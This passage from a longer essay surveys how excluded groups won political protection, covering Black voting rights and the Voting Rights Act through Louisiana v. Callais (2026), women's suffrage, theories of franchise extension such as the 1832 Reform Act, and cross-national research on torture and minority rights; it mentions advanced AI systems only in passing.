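About six million Black people left the South between 1910 and 1970, and in the North they could vote. Many settled in large states where the parties were evenly matched. Henry Lee Moon of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) called his 1948 book about them *Balance of Power: The Negro Vote*. That year President Harry Truman, a Democrat, needed their support and ordered equal treatment in the armed forces. In the presidential election he won Ohio by 7,107 votes and California by fewer than 18,000, and in both states his lead among Black voters was larger than his overall margin. In the South, Strom Thurmond of South Carolina ran against him as a segregationist and carried four states, including Louisiana.

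Black voters in Chicago gave national politicians a reason to care about Black people in Louisiana who could not vote. Republicans also competed for Black votes. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower won perhaps two-fifths of them, and the next year he signed the first civil rights act since 1875. The law was weak because southern senators had stripped out its strongest provision. Party competition in the North could put civil rights on the agenda, but a strong bill was still hard to pass while a Senate minority could filibuster.

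Where Black people could not vote, electoral competition could make things worse for them. George Wallace ran for governor of Alabama in 1958 as a relative moderate on race, with the NAACP's endorsement, and lost to a more hardline segregationist. He won in 1962 by promising to defend segregation without compromise. Because the electorate was overwhelmingly white, candidates had a strong incentive to show that they would defend segregation more firmly than their opponents.

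Protest let Black Americans put pressure on segregation without relying on their own votes. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington, and Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defence industries to prevent it. Most bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, were Black, so their boycott of 1955–56 hurt the bus company badly. Demonstrations in Birmingham in 1963 disrupted business, and television showed the police using dogs and fire hoses on children. The protesters were pressing local merchants and also trying to reach sympathizers elsewhere whose representatives had votes in Congress.

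The rivalry with the Soviet Union made these pictures more damaging. Both powers wanted allies among the new states of Asia and Africa, and Soviet broadcasters covered American racism heavily. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was harming American foreign policy. The legal historian Mary Dudziak, in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), argues that such concerns helped bring about reform. She also finds that they favoured changes that looked good abroad, and that the government silenced some Black critics. It took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois. The rivalry had lasted almost twenty years when Congress passed a strong voting law, so it can't have been sufficient. It probably mattered most to presidents and diplomats, who had to deal with foreign governments, and very little to Mississippi sheriffs.

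### Whether the courts helped

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg disputes the common claim that the ruling proves judges can protect a minority that elected politicians ignore. He argues that courts can't do much alone, since they have no money or police and depend on other officials to carry out their orders.

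Rosenberg's best evidence is the pace of desegregation. Ten years after *Brown*, only 1.2% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. New Orleans began to desegregate in 1960, under a federal judge's order and against furious opposition from Louisiana's legislature, by sending four Black girls to two white schools. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then let federal officials cut off money to segregated districts, and a 1965 law greatly increased the money at stake. By the 1972–73 school year, the share was 91%. Rosenberg also looked for signs that *Brown* had helped indirectly, by inspiring activists or drawing press attention, and found few.

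Michael Klarman, a legal historian, thinks *Brown* mattered mainly through the reaction against it. In *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), he argues that the ruling drove moderate politicians in the South from power and brought in hard-line segregationists. Their violence against protesters in the 1960s then turned northern opinion in favour of strong civil rights laws. He also doubts that the justices were defending a minority against the nation. About half of Americans already agreed with *Brown* in 1954, and he thinks the Court probably wouldn't have ruled the same way a generation earlier.

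Defenders of *Brown* reply that Rosenberg asks for too direct a link. David Garrow, a biographer of Martin Luther King, points to what Montgomery's activists said at the time. On the first night of the bus boycott, King told the crowd, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong." The boycott ended only after the Court struck down bus segregation in 1956. Judges also contributed to the later surge in school desegregation by rejecting evasive plans in 1968 and demanding immediate action in 1969. Rosenberg can accept much of this, since he allows that courts succeed when other branches support them. But Black residents of Baton Rouge had boycotted their buses in 1953, before *Brown*, so activists did not need the ruling to come up with the idea.

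*Smith v. Allwright* (1944), a less famous case, is better evidence that courts can help. In it the Supreme Court ended the white primary, which southern Democrats had used to keep Black voters out of the election that in practice decided who took office. Louisiana had fewer than a thousand registered Black voters in 1940 and about 161,000 in 1956. Klarman himself considers the ruling effective. He suggests that white southerners resisted it less fiercely than school integration, and that returning Black soldiers were ready to use it. Registration in the South then stalled at well under half of Black adults, because registrars could still use literacy tests. Court rulings seem to have helped most when they gave people a power, such as the vote, that they could keep using without further help from judges.

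### What the vote brought after 1965

On 7 March 1965 police in Selma, Alabama, beat people marching for the right to vote, and television showed the beatings across the country. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act five months later. Northern Democrats had needed Republican votes to get it through the Senate, where ending debate took two-thirds of those voting. The Act suspended literacy tests in Louisiana, five other states and 40 counties of North Carolina, and allowed federal examiners to register voters. Under Section 5, places with a record of low participation and discriminatory tests had to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any election rule.

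*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington 2012) reports that average Black registration rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968 in southern states with literacy tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in southern states without them. The paper then examines whether more votes brought more state money, using state grants to local governments from 1957 to 1982. Nearly three-quarters of this grant money paid for education.

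The method makes three comparisons. Suppose that one county in Louisiana is 40% Black and another is 20% Black, and that after 1965 state aid per person grows by 12% more in the first than in the second. Aid may have been shifting towards Black areas across the South for other reasons, so we also compare two similar counties in Texas, which had no literacy test, and find that the one with the larger Black share gained only 2% more. The remaining 10% is the estimated effect of abolishing the test. These numbers are invented, but the 10% matches the actual result of about 5% more aid for every ten percentage points of Black population. The average county in a literacy-test state gained 12.4%.

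The 2014 journal version of *Valuing the Vote* reaches the same conclusion over a 20-year period. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives a somewhat larger average effect, 16.4%, from a version later than the 2012 draft.

The gains came from white politicians responding to new Black voters. The South had no Black governors in those years and few Black legislators, whose numbers grew more slowly in the states that had used literacy tests. Wallace, who had called for segregation forever in 1963, said in 1971 that Alabama belonged to Black and white alike, although he had just won an openly racist campaign. Thurmond voted in 1982 to extend the Voting Rights Act. Edwin Edwards, a governor of Louisiana, credited Black votes with better schools, roads and sewers in Black neighbourhoods. Black voters were a minority in every southern state, but a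 governor who needed their votes for a majority could win them by providing services such as paved streets.

The main weakness is that the data cover whole counties. Cascio and Washington acknowledge that a county with many Black residents could have received more money and spent it on its white schools. They find that the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same counties, which makes that less likely. Counties with and without literacy tests might also have diverged after 1965 for some other reason, but their trends were similar beforehand, and the results hold after adjusting for school desegregation and Black political activism. Together with Naidu's, the study gives good evidence that the vote itself affected what governments did for Black southerners, since public money moved away from them when they lost the vote and back towards them when they regained it.

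Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, argues that the Voting Rights Act brought economic gains to white as well as Black southerners. He also credits it with 25 years of real competition between the parties, with strong biracial coalitions in the Democratic Party. That competition weakened in the 1990s, when Republicans came to dominate much of the region.

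### The law in late 2026

The Voting Rights Act has lost much of its force since 2013. In 2006 Congress had renewed preclearance for 25 years, by 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that decided which places needed preclearance, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5, which requires preclearance, is still law but has almost no effect without a formula. Congress could write a new formula, and the House passed one in 2021, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

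This left Section 2, which applies nationwide and lets voters sue over discriminatory rules and district maps. Congress amended it in 1982 to cover rules with a discriminatory result, whatever their purpose. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a minority group large and compact enough to form a majority in a district could challenge a map if its members voted together and the white majority usually defeated their candidates. In some cases the state then had to draw a district where the minority group formed a majority.

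Louisiana's population is about one-third Black. After the 2020 census its legislature drew six congressional districts, only one of them with a Black majority. A federal judge held that this probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, and the state drew a second majority-Black district. Voters who described themselves as non-Black then sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race. On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three, in *Louisiana v. Callais*. The decision holds that a map violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

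The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that under the new test, challengers must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's legitimate aims. Those aims may include protecting incumbents and helping one party, since the Court ruled in 2019 that federal judges can't hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Challengers must also show that voters divide by race in a way that party doesn't explain. In Louisiana most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. Republicans would therefore nearly always lose a seat if a map added a majority-Black district, and the map would fail the test if keeping that seat was one of the state's aims.

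Justice Samuel Alito defends the test by arguing that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, so a law that enforces it can't go much further. He adds that Black turnout in the South has caught up, and that without the new test Democrats could present a partisan complaint as a racial one. According to KIOS's *The U.S. Supreme Court strikes another severe blow* (2026), a lawyer for the winning side told reporters that the decision brings the country closer to a "colorblind society". Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*, called Section 2 "all but dead-letter" because proving a racial motive is nearly impossible. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that the Court had done most for minority voters when it upheld and applied protections Congress had enacted, which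 fits Rosenberg's view of how courts succeed.

Alito is right that party and race are hard to separate in Louisiana, but this also makes Kagan's fear realistic. In the 1970s governors gained by adding Black voters to their coalitions, whereas a legislature whose majority expects almost no Black votes gains more by spreading Black voters across districts where they will lose. After the ruling, Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, suspended the House primaries, and a month later the legislature passed a map that removed one of the two majority-Black districts (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case over the districts for the state's own supreme court. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes how *Callais* undid that victory before the special elections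 it should have led to.

Black citizens have not lost the vote, as they did in the 1890s. Literacy tests remain illegal, and a state that openly barred people from voting because of their race would violate the Fifteenth Amendment. District lines also do not affect statewide elections. John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, won the governorship of Louisiana in 2015 and 2019 with nearly all the Black vote and a minority of the white vote. On his second day in office he ordered the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which his Republican predecessor had refused. But Republicans have won most other recent statewide elections there, including the 2023 governor's race, which Jeff Landry won.

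## How women won the vote from male electorates and legislatures

Black southerners first got the vote after a civil war had left vacant the seats of opponents who could have blocked it. In many countries women got the vote from all-male parliaments and electorates without a similar political breakdown. In 1880 almost no women could vote in national elections, but by 1930 more than thirty countries let them vote on the same terms as men.

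In *Women & the Vote* (2020), the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele sorts the countries that enfranchised women by how the reform came about. In 15% of them, men and women got the vote together. In 28%, a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed women's suffrage, and 14% took a mixed path, often on returning to democracy. In the largest group, 44%, some men already had the vote and later agreed to share it. These countries are the best place to look for cases where rivalry among insiders helped outsiders get in.

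### What politicians had to gain

Politicians in office won under the existing rules, so most have little reason to give the vote to a great many new people. In *Forging the Franchise*, Teele argues that they changed their minds when elections were competitive, when they expected women to favour their party, and when there was a broad suffrage movement. The movement gave politicians information about what women wanted and a network for getting women to the polls.

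A hypothetical example shows why competition between parties matters. Suppose a party has 49,000 male votes, its rival has 51,000, and 40,000 women would vote if they could. The party would win with the votes of just over 21,000 women, or about 53%. If it had only 30,000 male votes to its rival's 70,000, the votes of all 40,000 women would only produce a tie, and the rival would already be safe without them. Women could decide only the close contest, and even then the party would need enough power to change the law before it lost office.

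Teele's account helps explain sudden reversals, as in Quebec, where the Liberals came to support women's suffrage at the end of the 1930s because they hoped to win with women's votes. It also explains why conservatives were often willing to give women the vote. In 32 countries Teele examined, the heads of state who presided over reform were split almost evenly between left, centre and right.

Parties also tried to choose which women would get the vote. Norway began in 1907 with women who owned property, and Britain in 1918 with women over 30 who met a property test. In 1917 Canada's government, which wanted support for conscription, gave the vote to female relatives of soldiers and took it away from many immigrants born in enemy countries.

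In Britain the main suffrage organization allied with the young Labour Party. In 1912 Labour promised to oppose any franchise bill that left women out. Although the suffragists could not vote, they could campaign for Labour candidates, and they began raising money for them. Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, considers this alliance central to women's inclusion in the 1918 Act.

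### Colorado and the American West

Colorado's male voters rejected women's suffrage in a referendum in 1877. In 1892 the Populists, who drew support from farmers and silver miners, won the governorship and upset the balance between Republicans and Democrats. The next year Populist legislators supplied most of the votes to call a second referendum. This time men approved suffrage by 35,798 to 29,451. Rebecca Mead's *How the Vote Was Won* attributes the western referenda of the 1890s generally to Populist support, and notes that women could threaten to abandon parties that ignored them.

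The Populists got little in return. Their governor, Davis Waite, lost in 1894 and blamed women voters, and the three women who won seats in the legislature that year were all Republicans. But women kept the vote, because any party that tried to take it away would have had to face them at the next election.

Women in Wyoming won the vote in 1869 and nearly lost it two years later. The territory's law was the first in the country to grant women full suffrage, and Helton's *Woman Suffrage in the West* traces it to a legislator named William Bright. Democrats held every seat in the legislature, so party competition can't explain the law in any simple way. The Republican governor, John Campbell, reportedly signed it because he remembered a women's meeting he had enjoyed as a child. In 1871 the Democrats, disappointed by how women had voted, passed a repeal. Campbell vetoed it, and the upper house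 fell one vote short of overriding him, so the veto protected a right women already had. In Utah, also a territory, women gained the vote in 1870, but Congress took it away in 1887 as part of its campaign against polygamy.

The evidence for Teele's explanation of the American pattern is reasonable but mixed. *Remember the Ladies*, the American chapter of the book, stresses both the growing membership of a large non-partisan suffrage organization and competition in state legislatures. But *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006) cites historians who found that the strength of suffrage movements matched the passage of suffrage laws remarkably poorly. Teele could reply that her explanation predicts that even a strong movement will fail where no party needs it.

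In New York, close elections were evidently not enough to win women the vote. The two parties were so evenly matched there that Grover Cleveland carried the state, and with it the presidency, by about 1,100 votes in 1884. Yet the legislature rejected every appeal for women's suffrage from 1876 to 1913 (Laurel Thatcher Ulrich, *Woman Suffrage West to East*, 2020). Politicians who already knew how to get their own supporters to the polls may have preferred those supporters to new voters they couldn't predict. New York's men finally approved women's suffrage in 1917, after Tammany Hall, the Democratic organization that dominated New York City, stopped opposing it.

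Western women also helped women in the rest of the country, much as Black voters in Chicago later helped Black people in Louisiana. The House of Representatives rejected a suffrage amendment in January 1915 but passed one in 1919. By then many more members had women among their voters and could not safely oppose it.

### Why France waited until 1944

French politics between the wars was competitive, with several parties and short-lived governments. In May 1919 the lower house voted for women's suffrage by more than three to one. In November 1922 the Senate voted 156 to 134 against discussing the bill's articles. The lower house supported women's suffrage several more times, including in July 1936 with no votes against, but the Senate never agreed.

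The strongest opposition came from the Radicals, an anticlerical party of the centre that was powerful in the Senate and sat in most governing coalitions. They believed that women were more devout than men and would vote as their priests advised, so the party whose consent mattered most expected reform to weaken it. Support for reform in the lower house was probably weaker than the large majorities there suggest, since members could vote for it to please suffragists and rely on the Senate to block it.

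French suffragists were divided over the same question. Maria Deraismes, a leading republican feminist, helped keep the vote off the agenda of a women's rights congress in Paris in 1878. Teele attributes France's delay partly to suffragists' cautious tactics. She finds similar doubts in Chile, where the feminist Amanda Labarca worried in 1922 that women's votes would strengthen the clerical party. According to the publisher's summary of Teele's book, some women who wanted the vote in principle mobilized against getting it where political rifts were deep enough.

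The Senate lost its power when the Third Republic collapsed in 1940. In March 1944 an assembly of Resistance members and former parliamentarians in Algiers voted 51 to 16 for a Communist's proposal to give women the vote, and Charles de Gaulle's provisional government made it law in April. In the first decades after the war, French women voted further to the right than men, as the Radicals had feared. Madison wanted a second legislative chamber to restrain the first, and in France such a chamber kept women from voting for more than twenty years.

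### Fear and self-interest in franchise reform

Teele's account concerns parties that compete for votes. Two older theories try to explain why an elite would share power at all with the people below it. Both explain the extension of the vote to poorer men at least as well as its extension to women.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. The rich could have promised the poor money instead, but the poor could threaten them only occasionally and could not have enforced the promise once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise more believable because it gave the poor a say in future taxes.

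Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. Suppose that a revolution today would be worth 60 units to the poor. In a year of unrest the rich would pay them up to 10 units to stay quiet, but in a calm year they would pay nothing. If one unit next year is worth 0.9 today, and *q* is the chance of unrest in each later year, continued rule by the rich is worth 10 + 90*q* to the poor:

- If unrest is rare and *q* is 0.1, the total is 19 units. The poor would rather revolt.
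- If unrest is frequent and *q* is 0.8, the total is 82 units. They accept the payments and remain outsiders.

Suppose also that the vote would bring the poor 7 units every year, starting now. That is worth 70 in total, so when unrest is rare the rich can prevent a revolution by extending the vote. Oddly, people who can threaten the elite all the time may be less likely to get the vote. The theory treats the vote as hard to take back, but the South's experience after 1890 casts doubt on that.

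In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a theory that doesn't rely on elites' fear. When few people vote, a candidate can win by handing out favours to just over half of them. Suppose a government has 120 units to spend, and sewers costing 120 would be worth 15 to every voter. With ten voters, a candidate can offer six of them 20 units each and beat a rival who promises sewers. With twenty voters, he needs eleven and can offer each only about 11 units, so he loses to the rival.

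Under the system of favours, the original ten voters get an average of 12 units each, and four of them get nothing. Each would get 15 from sewers. So most of them may want to enlarge the electorate, even if nobody threatens them and they don't care about the new voters. The argument is weaker if the new voters will use their votes to tax the old ones.

### The 1832 Reform Act

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gives some evidence about the role of fear in extending the vote. Before the Act, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and most large industrial cities had no members of Parliament. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, burn haystacks and extort money from farmers. These "Swing riots", named after the fictitious Captain Swing whose signature appeared on threatening letters, spread across much of southern England and peaked in November.

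Most of the riots occurred between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was effectively a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, could therefore examine whether voters turned to reform where riots had occurred nearby. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, and related the count to the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won there in 1831. They accounted for earlier Whig support, population, local employment, and whether a rich patron controlled the seat.

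Each additional riot raised the Whig share by about 0.47 percentage points. The average Whig share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck describe that as about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no significant effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen near home. The riots also weren't linked to the 1830 result, before the unrest began, as they would have been if rioting had simply been common in places that already leaned Whig.

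Some unknown cause might still have produced both riots and Whig votes. Because the riots spread along roads from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, Aidt and Franck also predicted each constituency's riots from its travelling distance to there. This method gives an effect about five times as large. It implies that an average of 9.5 riots added 24 points to the Whig share, almost twice the actual rise, so the smaller estimate seems safer. Distance also becomes a weak predictor of riots once the analysis includes latitude and longitude. But the effect has the same direction under every method, and I put more weight on the direction than on the size.

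Fear was probably not the only motive. The bill had passed an earlier Commons vote by 302 to 301, and in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* Aidt and Franck find that reform also had some popular support. The Whigs had favoured votes for property owners long before the riots, partly because they expected these voters' support.

The rioters gained nothing from the Act. It gave the vote to town householders with property worth £10 a year and to some better-off tenants in the counties, and roughly doubled the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population. Farm labourers still could not vote. The Whig government had put down their riots, and the courts had hanged 19 men and sent several hundred to Australia. Frightened insiders gave the vote to the outsiders they feared least, perhaps to keep them from leading the rest. The Act also limited the new franchise to "male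 persons".

Fear of revolution explains women's suffrage less well. British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to empty buildings before the First World War, but the government imprisoned them and did not give way. Lizzeri and Persico's theory might fit better, since enfranchising women roughly doubled the electorate, which should have made spending on sewers more attractive to politicians than handing out favours.

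### What women's votes did for children

Miller's 2008 study is about what American governments did after women could vote. In 1900, about one in five children born in American cities died before age five. Scientists had recently learned that washing hands and boiling milk and water prevented many of these deaths, but parents still had to be told. Women's organizations had long wanted governments to pay for teaching them.

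Twenty-nine of the 48 states gave women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended suffrage nationwide in 1920. Miller used the different dates to test whether child deaths and public spending departed from their earlier trends when each state gave women the vote. Child mortality fell by 8–15%. State and local public health spending rose by about 20% according to Miller's 2006 draft, while Almendron's *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world* gives about 35% for local spending. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that were leading causes of child death, such as diphtheria and diarrhoeal disease, as we would expect if hygiene campaigns were responsible.

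Congress also responded, passing the Sheppard-Towner Act in 1921, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for maternal and child health. Miller quotes a historian who thought that the "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls". Over the next seven years the programme held 183,252 health conferences and sent workers to more than three million homes.

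Teele's argument complicates Miller's, because if competitive states enfranchised women earlier, competition might also have made them spend more on health. Against this, Miller reports that child mortality did not shift just before the suffrage laws passed, that state characteristics in 1900 don't predict when the laws passed, and that the effects were similar in states where the amendment imposed suffrage. The last point is the most convincing, because those states didn't choose their date. But they all changed in 1920, soon after a war and an influenza pandemic, so the effects there are harder to interpret.

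Death records are also thin for many of the early western adopters, because only ten states belonged to the national death registration system in 1900 and it did not cover every state until 1933. Since Miller wrote, econometricians have also shown that comparing places that adopt a law at different times can mislead if the law's effects grow over time, because early adopters then make poor comparisons for later ones. These problems don't show that Miller's result is wrong, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

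Later work on education supports this. *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, by Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, finds that disadvantaged children, especially Black children and white children in the South, stayed in education longer if they were of school age when women gained the vote. Higher school spending explains most of the gain. Earnings also rose, though not for Black southerners. These gains went to children, who could not vote themselves but whom the new voters cared about.

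### Why recruitment worked for women

Women were worth recruiting as voters because no other excluded group could double the electorate. They also belonged to every class and region, so a party that expected to lose among rural women might win among urban ones, and few parties had reason to think that women would unite against them. Recruitment stalled where a party did think so, as the French Radicals did.

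Women also lived with the men who voted. A man who voted against women's suffrage was denying the vote to his own wife and daughters, while few white southerners had Black relatives whom they acknowledged. This gave women more sympathizers among voters than other excluded groups had. It may also have given men a selfish reason to help. All-male legislatures in America and Britain let married women own property decades before most women could vote. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt suggest in *Women's Liberation* (2009) that men gave up some power over their wives in exchange for more security for their daughters and better-educated grandchildren. But men had lived with women for thousands of years without sharing power, and opponents of suffrage argued that because a couple shared a household, the husband already voted on his wife's behalf.

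Women's work was just as necessary in 1700 as in 1900, so it can't by itself explain when women won the vote. Wartime jobs made that work more visible, and several governments cited it when they changed the law. But Teele reports that the statistical link between war and women's suffrage comes mainly from European countries and the Second World War. Women's work seems to have mattered more as an answer to the claim that women contributed nothing to the state than as a threat.

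Women's ability to reward politicians' support with votes probably mattered most, because it gave selfish politicians a reason to act. This required rival parties that might lose elections and expected to need votes again. People could not assume that advanced AI systems would expect to need their votes. Women also had to be organized enough to make politicians believe that they would reward supporters and punish opponents. That belief weakened in the 1920s, when women turned out in smaller numbers than men and did not vote as a bloc. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that some of the gains that followed suffrage were later reversed. Congress let the Sheppard-Towner programme expire in 1929, but it did not try to take back women's right to vote.

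## What comparisons across many countries show

Researchers have compared how governments in many countries treat the weaker people they rule, much as Fazal compared the survival of weak states. Their measures are crude, such as a rating of how much a government tortures or the share of ethnic groups with a place in government. Countries with free elections and strong courts also tend to be richer and more peaceful, so it is hard to tell which of these protects people.

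### Who is safe from torture

A prisoner in a police cell has almost no power over the people who hold him, which makes torture a good test of whether institutions protect the weak. Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore, in *What Stops the Torture?* (2010), examined when governments that torture stop. They compared countries year by year in the 1980s and 1990s, using ratings drawn from human rights reports. A state that tortured in one year had a 93% chance of torturing in the next. At that rate, nearly half of these states would torture in every one of the next ten years.

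Governments that used torture rarely stopped while they faced violent opposition, whatever their institutions. Once the violence had ended, states with popular suffrage and a free press were considerably more likely to stop, while states with more veto points, meaning offices or parties that can block a change of policy, were less likely to. Ending torture usually takes new rules, inspections and prosecutions, which vetoes can block, so the checks that Madison relied on seem to have prolonged the abuse. The torture ratings cover whole countries, so they don't show which prisoners benefited when torture stopped.

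*Democracy and police violence* (Jackson, Hall and Hill 2018) later separated victims by group, using torture allegations that Amnesty International made between 1995 and 2005. Police were less likely to torture political dissidents in democracies than elsewhere. The paper found weaker evidence that democracy protected criminal suspects, and none that it protected marginalized communities. This is roughly what we would expect from the precedent argument. Politicians on both sides have reason to want dissidents safe, because today's dissidents may be in government after the next election. Few politicians expect to become undocumented migrants, so they have less of this incentive to protect migrants. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that democracy fails to protect marginalized communities, though. Amnesty can also investigate more freely in democracies, which may make their police look worse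 by comparison.

Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, used a statistical model that accounts for unreported torture. They found that contested elections were associated with more torture that leaves scars. They explain this by saying that the victims are mostly people voters find threatening. Powerful courts were associated with more "clean" torture, which leaves no marks to show a judge, so courts may change how people are tortured without stopping torture.

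Between 1972 and 1991, Chicago police under the commander Jon Burge tortured more than a hundred Black suspects, using electric shocks and plastic bags, and courts convicted many of them on their confessions. *Chicago Police Torture and the Limits of Human Rights Enforcement* argues that this violence persisted for much the same reasons as similar violence in younger and poorer democracies. Black Chicagoans could vote, and the city had a Black mayor from 1983 to 1987, but murder suspects had few defenders.

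### Checks on the executive

The political scientist Jason Sorens studied repression of ethnic minorities more broadly. According to Samsonov's *Minorities in Dictatorship and Democracy* (2025), Sorens found in 2010 that constraints on the executive made new repression less likely but had no effect on repression already under way. This agrees with Conrad and Moore's result for veto points, and with the idea that gridlock protects outsiders only against new laws. Sorens also found that competitive political participation reduced both kinds of repression, while competition for the top office made repression more likely.

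Samsonov models why democracy might not help minorities much. One large ethnic group and several small ones have to divide a dollar. A randomly chosen group proposes a division, with each group's chance of being chosen equal to its share of the population. The proposal passes if groups with enough votes accept it. Otherwise the dollar shrinks and they try again. The number of votes needed represents how many people a leader has to satisfy.

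Suppose that the large group has 12 votes, ten minorities have one vote each, and a dollar loses 40% of its value in each round of delay. Samsonov's formulas then give the minorities these expected shares:

| Votes needed, out of 22 | Who can govern | Ten minorities' combined share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer | The large group alone, or minorities together | 45% |
| 11 or 12 | The large group alone | 25% |
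| 15 | The large group with three minorities | 29% |
| 17 | The large group with five minorities | 32% |
| 22 | Everyone together | 45% |

When few votes are needed, minorities can form a government of their own, as Samsonov thinks the Assads did in Syria. Under simple majority rule, the large group can govern alone. Further checks help the minorities once it can't, but a two-thirds rule raises their share only from 25% to 29%. Every minority in the model has a vote, and a group without one would get nothing under any rule.

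Samsonov's data only partly fit his model. In countries where one ethnic group is more than half of the population, he compared an index of checks and balances with the treatment of groups that make up less than a quarter. Where there were more checks, a smaller share of minorities had a role in government, but a larger share were free from discrimination. The second result contradicts the model. Both results come from scatterplots that don't account for wealth or any other factor, so they can't show that checks caused either one. Samsonov also cites Fox and Sandler's *Regime Types and Discrimination against Ethnoreligious Minorities* (2003), which found that semi-democracies discriminated least against ethnic minorities with a distinct religion, whereas his model predicts that they discriminate most.

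Averages may hide opposite effects in different countries. In a model by Ghosh and Mitra (2021), an elected government spends more on things that benefit the majority at the minorities' expense when one ethnic group is very dominant than when none is. A dictator spends less on them when one group is very dominant. A move to democracy could therefore help minorities in one country and hurt them in another.

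The most encouraging evidence concerns money. Mueller and Tapsoba studied 564 ethnic groups in 130 countries and rated each group's share of executive power on a seven-point scale. Groups that gained power became better off, except where the executive was strongly constrained, and this held even if one group had every executive post. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) reports that where several elected politicians shared responsibility for an area, fewer politically connected firms set up there, which left more room for others. Checks seem to limit favouritism, but a government that can't enrich its own group might still mistreat others. Most owners of unconnected firms can also vote, so the finding about firms may not apply to people who can't.

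### What a minority has to offer

In *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy*, Mukand and Rodrik (2020) explain why a country might hold fair elections and still mistreat its minorities. They distinguish three sets of rights. Property rights protect owners from having their wealth seized. Political rights let citizens choose their government in free elections. Civil rights mean that the state treats all groups equally, for instance in its courts and schools. An electoral democracy provides property and political rights, and a liberal democracy also provides civil rights.

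Democracy often begins with a bargain between a rich elite, which mainly wants to keep its property, and a majority, which mainly wants the vote. The elite has wealth to give up, and the majority has enough people to threaten a revolution. The minority has "neither the resources nor the numbers" to contribute, in the words of Mukand and Rodrik's 2015 working paper.

A much simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. A country has a small elite, a majority of 60 people and a minority of 30. Only the elite pays taxes, which fund schools.

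| Settlement | Elite pays | Majority's schools get | Minority's schools get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections only | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Elections and equal treatment | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Elite rule and equal treatment | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Equal treatment would cost the majority 30 units, so the majority prefers elections without equal treatment. The elite pays 90 either way, so it has no reason to insist on equal treatment for the minority. The minority would gain 30, but even if it could promise all of that to the majority, the majority would only break even.

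In the third settlement, which Mukand and Rodrik call a liberal autocracy, the elite wins the minority's support by treating everyone equally, but holds no elections. If the two groups together can hold off the majority, this saves the elite 60 units, and the minority prefers it to getting nothing. According to Samsonov's summary of the model, this settlement can happen when incomes are fairly equal, presumably because the majority then has less to gain from a revolution.

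Mukand and Rodrik conclude that liberal democracy needs both low inequality and weak divisions of identity. Where two groups speak the same language and live on the same streets, it is harder to build schools that only one of them can use. In the working paper, they add that movements against colonial rule usually formed around identity rather than class, which made liberal politics less likely afterwards.

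Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, fits this well. Its constitution at independence in 1948 barred laws that disadvantaged a particular community. Within two years Parliament had taken citizenship and the vote from most Tamils of recent Indian origin, even though the country needed their labour to pick tea, its main export. In 1953 the Privy Council in London, then Ceylon's highest court of appeal, upheld the legislation.

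South Africa's 1994 settlement was different because the elite was a minority. White South Africans owned most of the land and capital, controlled the army, and expected to lose every future election, so they had a reason to demand enforceable rights and something to trade for them. The African National Congress also wanted a bill of rights. The new Constitutional Court later used the equality clause to require same-sex marriage, which benefited people who had little to offer either side. Samsonov objects that real governments keep renegotiating how they treat minorities, whereas in the model they settle it once.

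### Rights with an organization behind them

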